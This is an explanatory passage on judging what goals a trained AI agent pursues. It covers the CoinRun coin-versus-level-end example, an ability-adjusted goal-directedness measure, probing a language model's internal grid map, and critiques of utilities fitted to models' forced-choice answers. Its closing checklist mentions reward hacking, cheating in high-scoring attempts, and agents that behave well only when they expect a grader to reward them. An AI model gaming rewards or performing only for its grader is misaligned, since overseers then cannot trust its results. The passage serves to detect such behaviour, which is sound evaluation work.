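On the CoinRun training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level predict the agent's moves equally well, so they get the same score no matter how many of those levels the evaluator observes. If the evaluator puts the coin behind the agent and the agent keeps going right, the goal of reaching the end still gets a high score, but the goal of reaching the coin predicts the agent's moves no better than chance.

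Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. An agent with mistaken beliefs can also appear to pursue a different goal. In principle, an evaluator can identify the goal by observing the agent in newly designed environments, except for differences such as scale that don't affect its choices. But this requires an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly, which language models don't.

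Psychologists have long used a practical version of this approach. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops going to the water's old location after minimal further training, its behaviour depends on a goal. If it keeps going there, it may be acting from habit. Moving the coin in CoinRun tests a trained agent in a similar way.

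### Separating goals from abilities

An agent can fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring how fully a language model uses the abilities it is known to have. For example, a model might measure a set of blocks correctly in 90% of trials and, given correct measurements, pick the right blocks in 80%. If it used both abilities fully, and errors were independent, it would complete the combined task 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 54% of the time, it achieves three quarters of what it could. A weaker model with success rates of 60% and 50% on the two steps is using its abilities fully if it completes the task the expected 30% of the time, even though its score is lower.

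Everitt and colleagues found that this kind of goal-directedness differed from task performance and was fairly consistent across tasks. The measure depends on testing every skill that the combined task needs. If the evaluator leaves one out, such as keeping track of many measurements, a model that lacks that skill can seem unmotivated.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids described in text. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

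However, a useless key sometimes drew the model away from the target. When the grid contained one, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On 11 × 11 grids, the best probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the target only approximately. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the map the probe recovered. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than from pursuing another goal.

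Some of those matches would happen by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is optimal, the share fell to 37.4%. When the researchers altered the model's activity to move the agent or the target, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once. The probes show that the model contains information about the target, but not exactly how the model uses it.

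### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took a more ambitious approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted utilities to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

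where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, for example, the model chooses A about 84% of the time. As with the Bradley-Terry formula, the utilities summarise how consistently the model chooses.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer preference cycles, and a utility function fitted their answers better. Some of the answers implied disturbing values, with human lives worth more in some countries than in others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

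Critics objected that the fitted values depend heavily on how the questions are framed, including the order of the options. If a model picks the first option 90% of the time and A always comes first, the model appears to strongly prefer A. Asking in both orders corrects this by bringing A's average to 50%, but the fit then treats a habit of picking the first option as indifference between the outcomes.

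A forced choice causes a deeper problem because the model can't answer that it has no preference. A model might choose A over B in 80% of forced choices, yet nearly always answer "neither" when the question allows it. The forced choices suggest a clear preference for A, while the answers with a "neither" option suggest almost none. Both sets of answers could be consistent, so a good fit to either set doesn't establish which format reveals what the model values, or whether either does.

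Despite this criticism, the results show that a model answers one kind of question in a regular way, which could matter if people use the model to answer such questions. But to claim that a model has a value system, researchers would need to show that its utilities stay roughly the same when the wording of the questions changes, and that they predict what the model does when it can act. Without that evidence, the utilities are better read as a summary of the model's answers in one format.

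### An order of checks

Someone judging a trained agent can begin with the cheapest checks:

1. Write down the intended result and measure it separately from the training score. If the score is high and the result is poor, suspect reward hacking.
2. Read the attempts with the highest scores as well as the failures. If the agent cheated in some of them, calculate the success rate with cheating as failure, as success and left out.
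3. Test the abilities that the task requires one at a time, so that a lack of skill doesn't look like the wrong goal.
4. List other goals that would have earned the same reward in training, and create situations in which they lead to different actions. Compare the results with how often an agent would succeed by accident.
5. Change what the agent believes about its scoring while keeping the task the same. If its behaviour follows the scoring and not the developer's wishes, good results may depend on the agent expecting a grader to reward them.
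6. Use probes to look for information about the suspected goal, then alter that information to see whether the agent's actions change.
7. Repeat the checks after further training and before using the agent in new conditions, since both can change the goal that it pursues.
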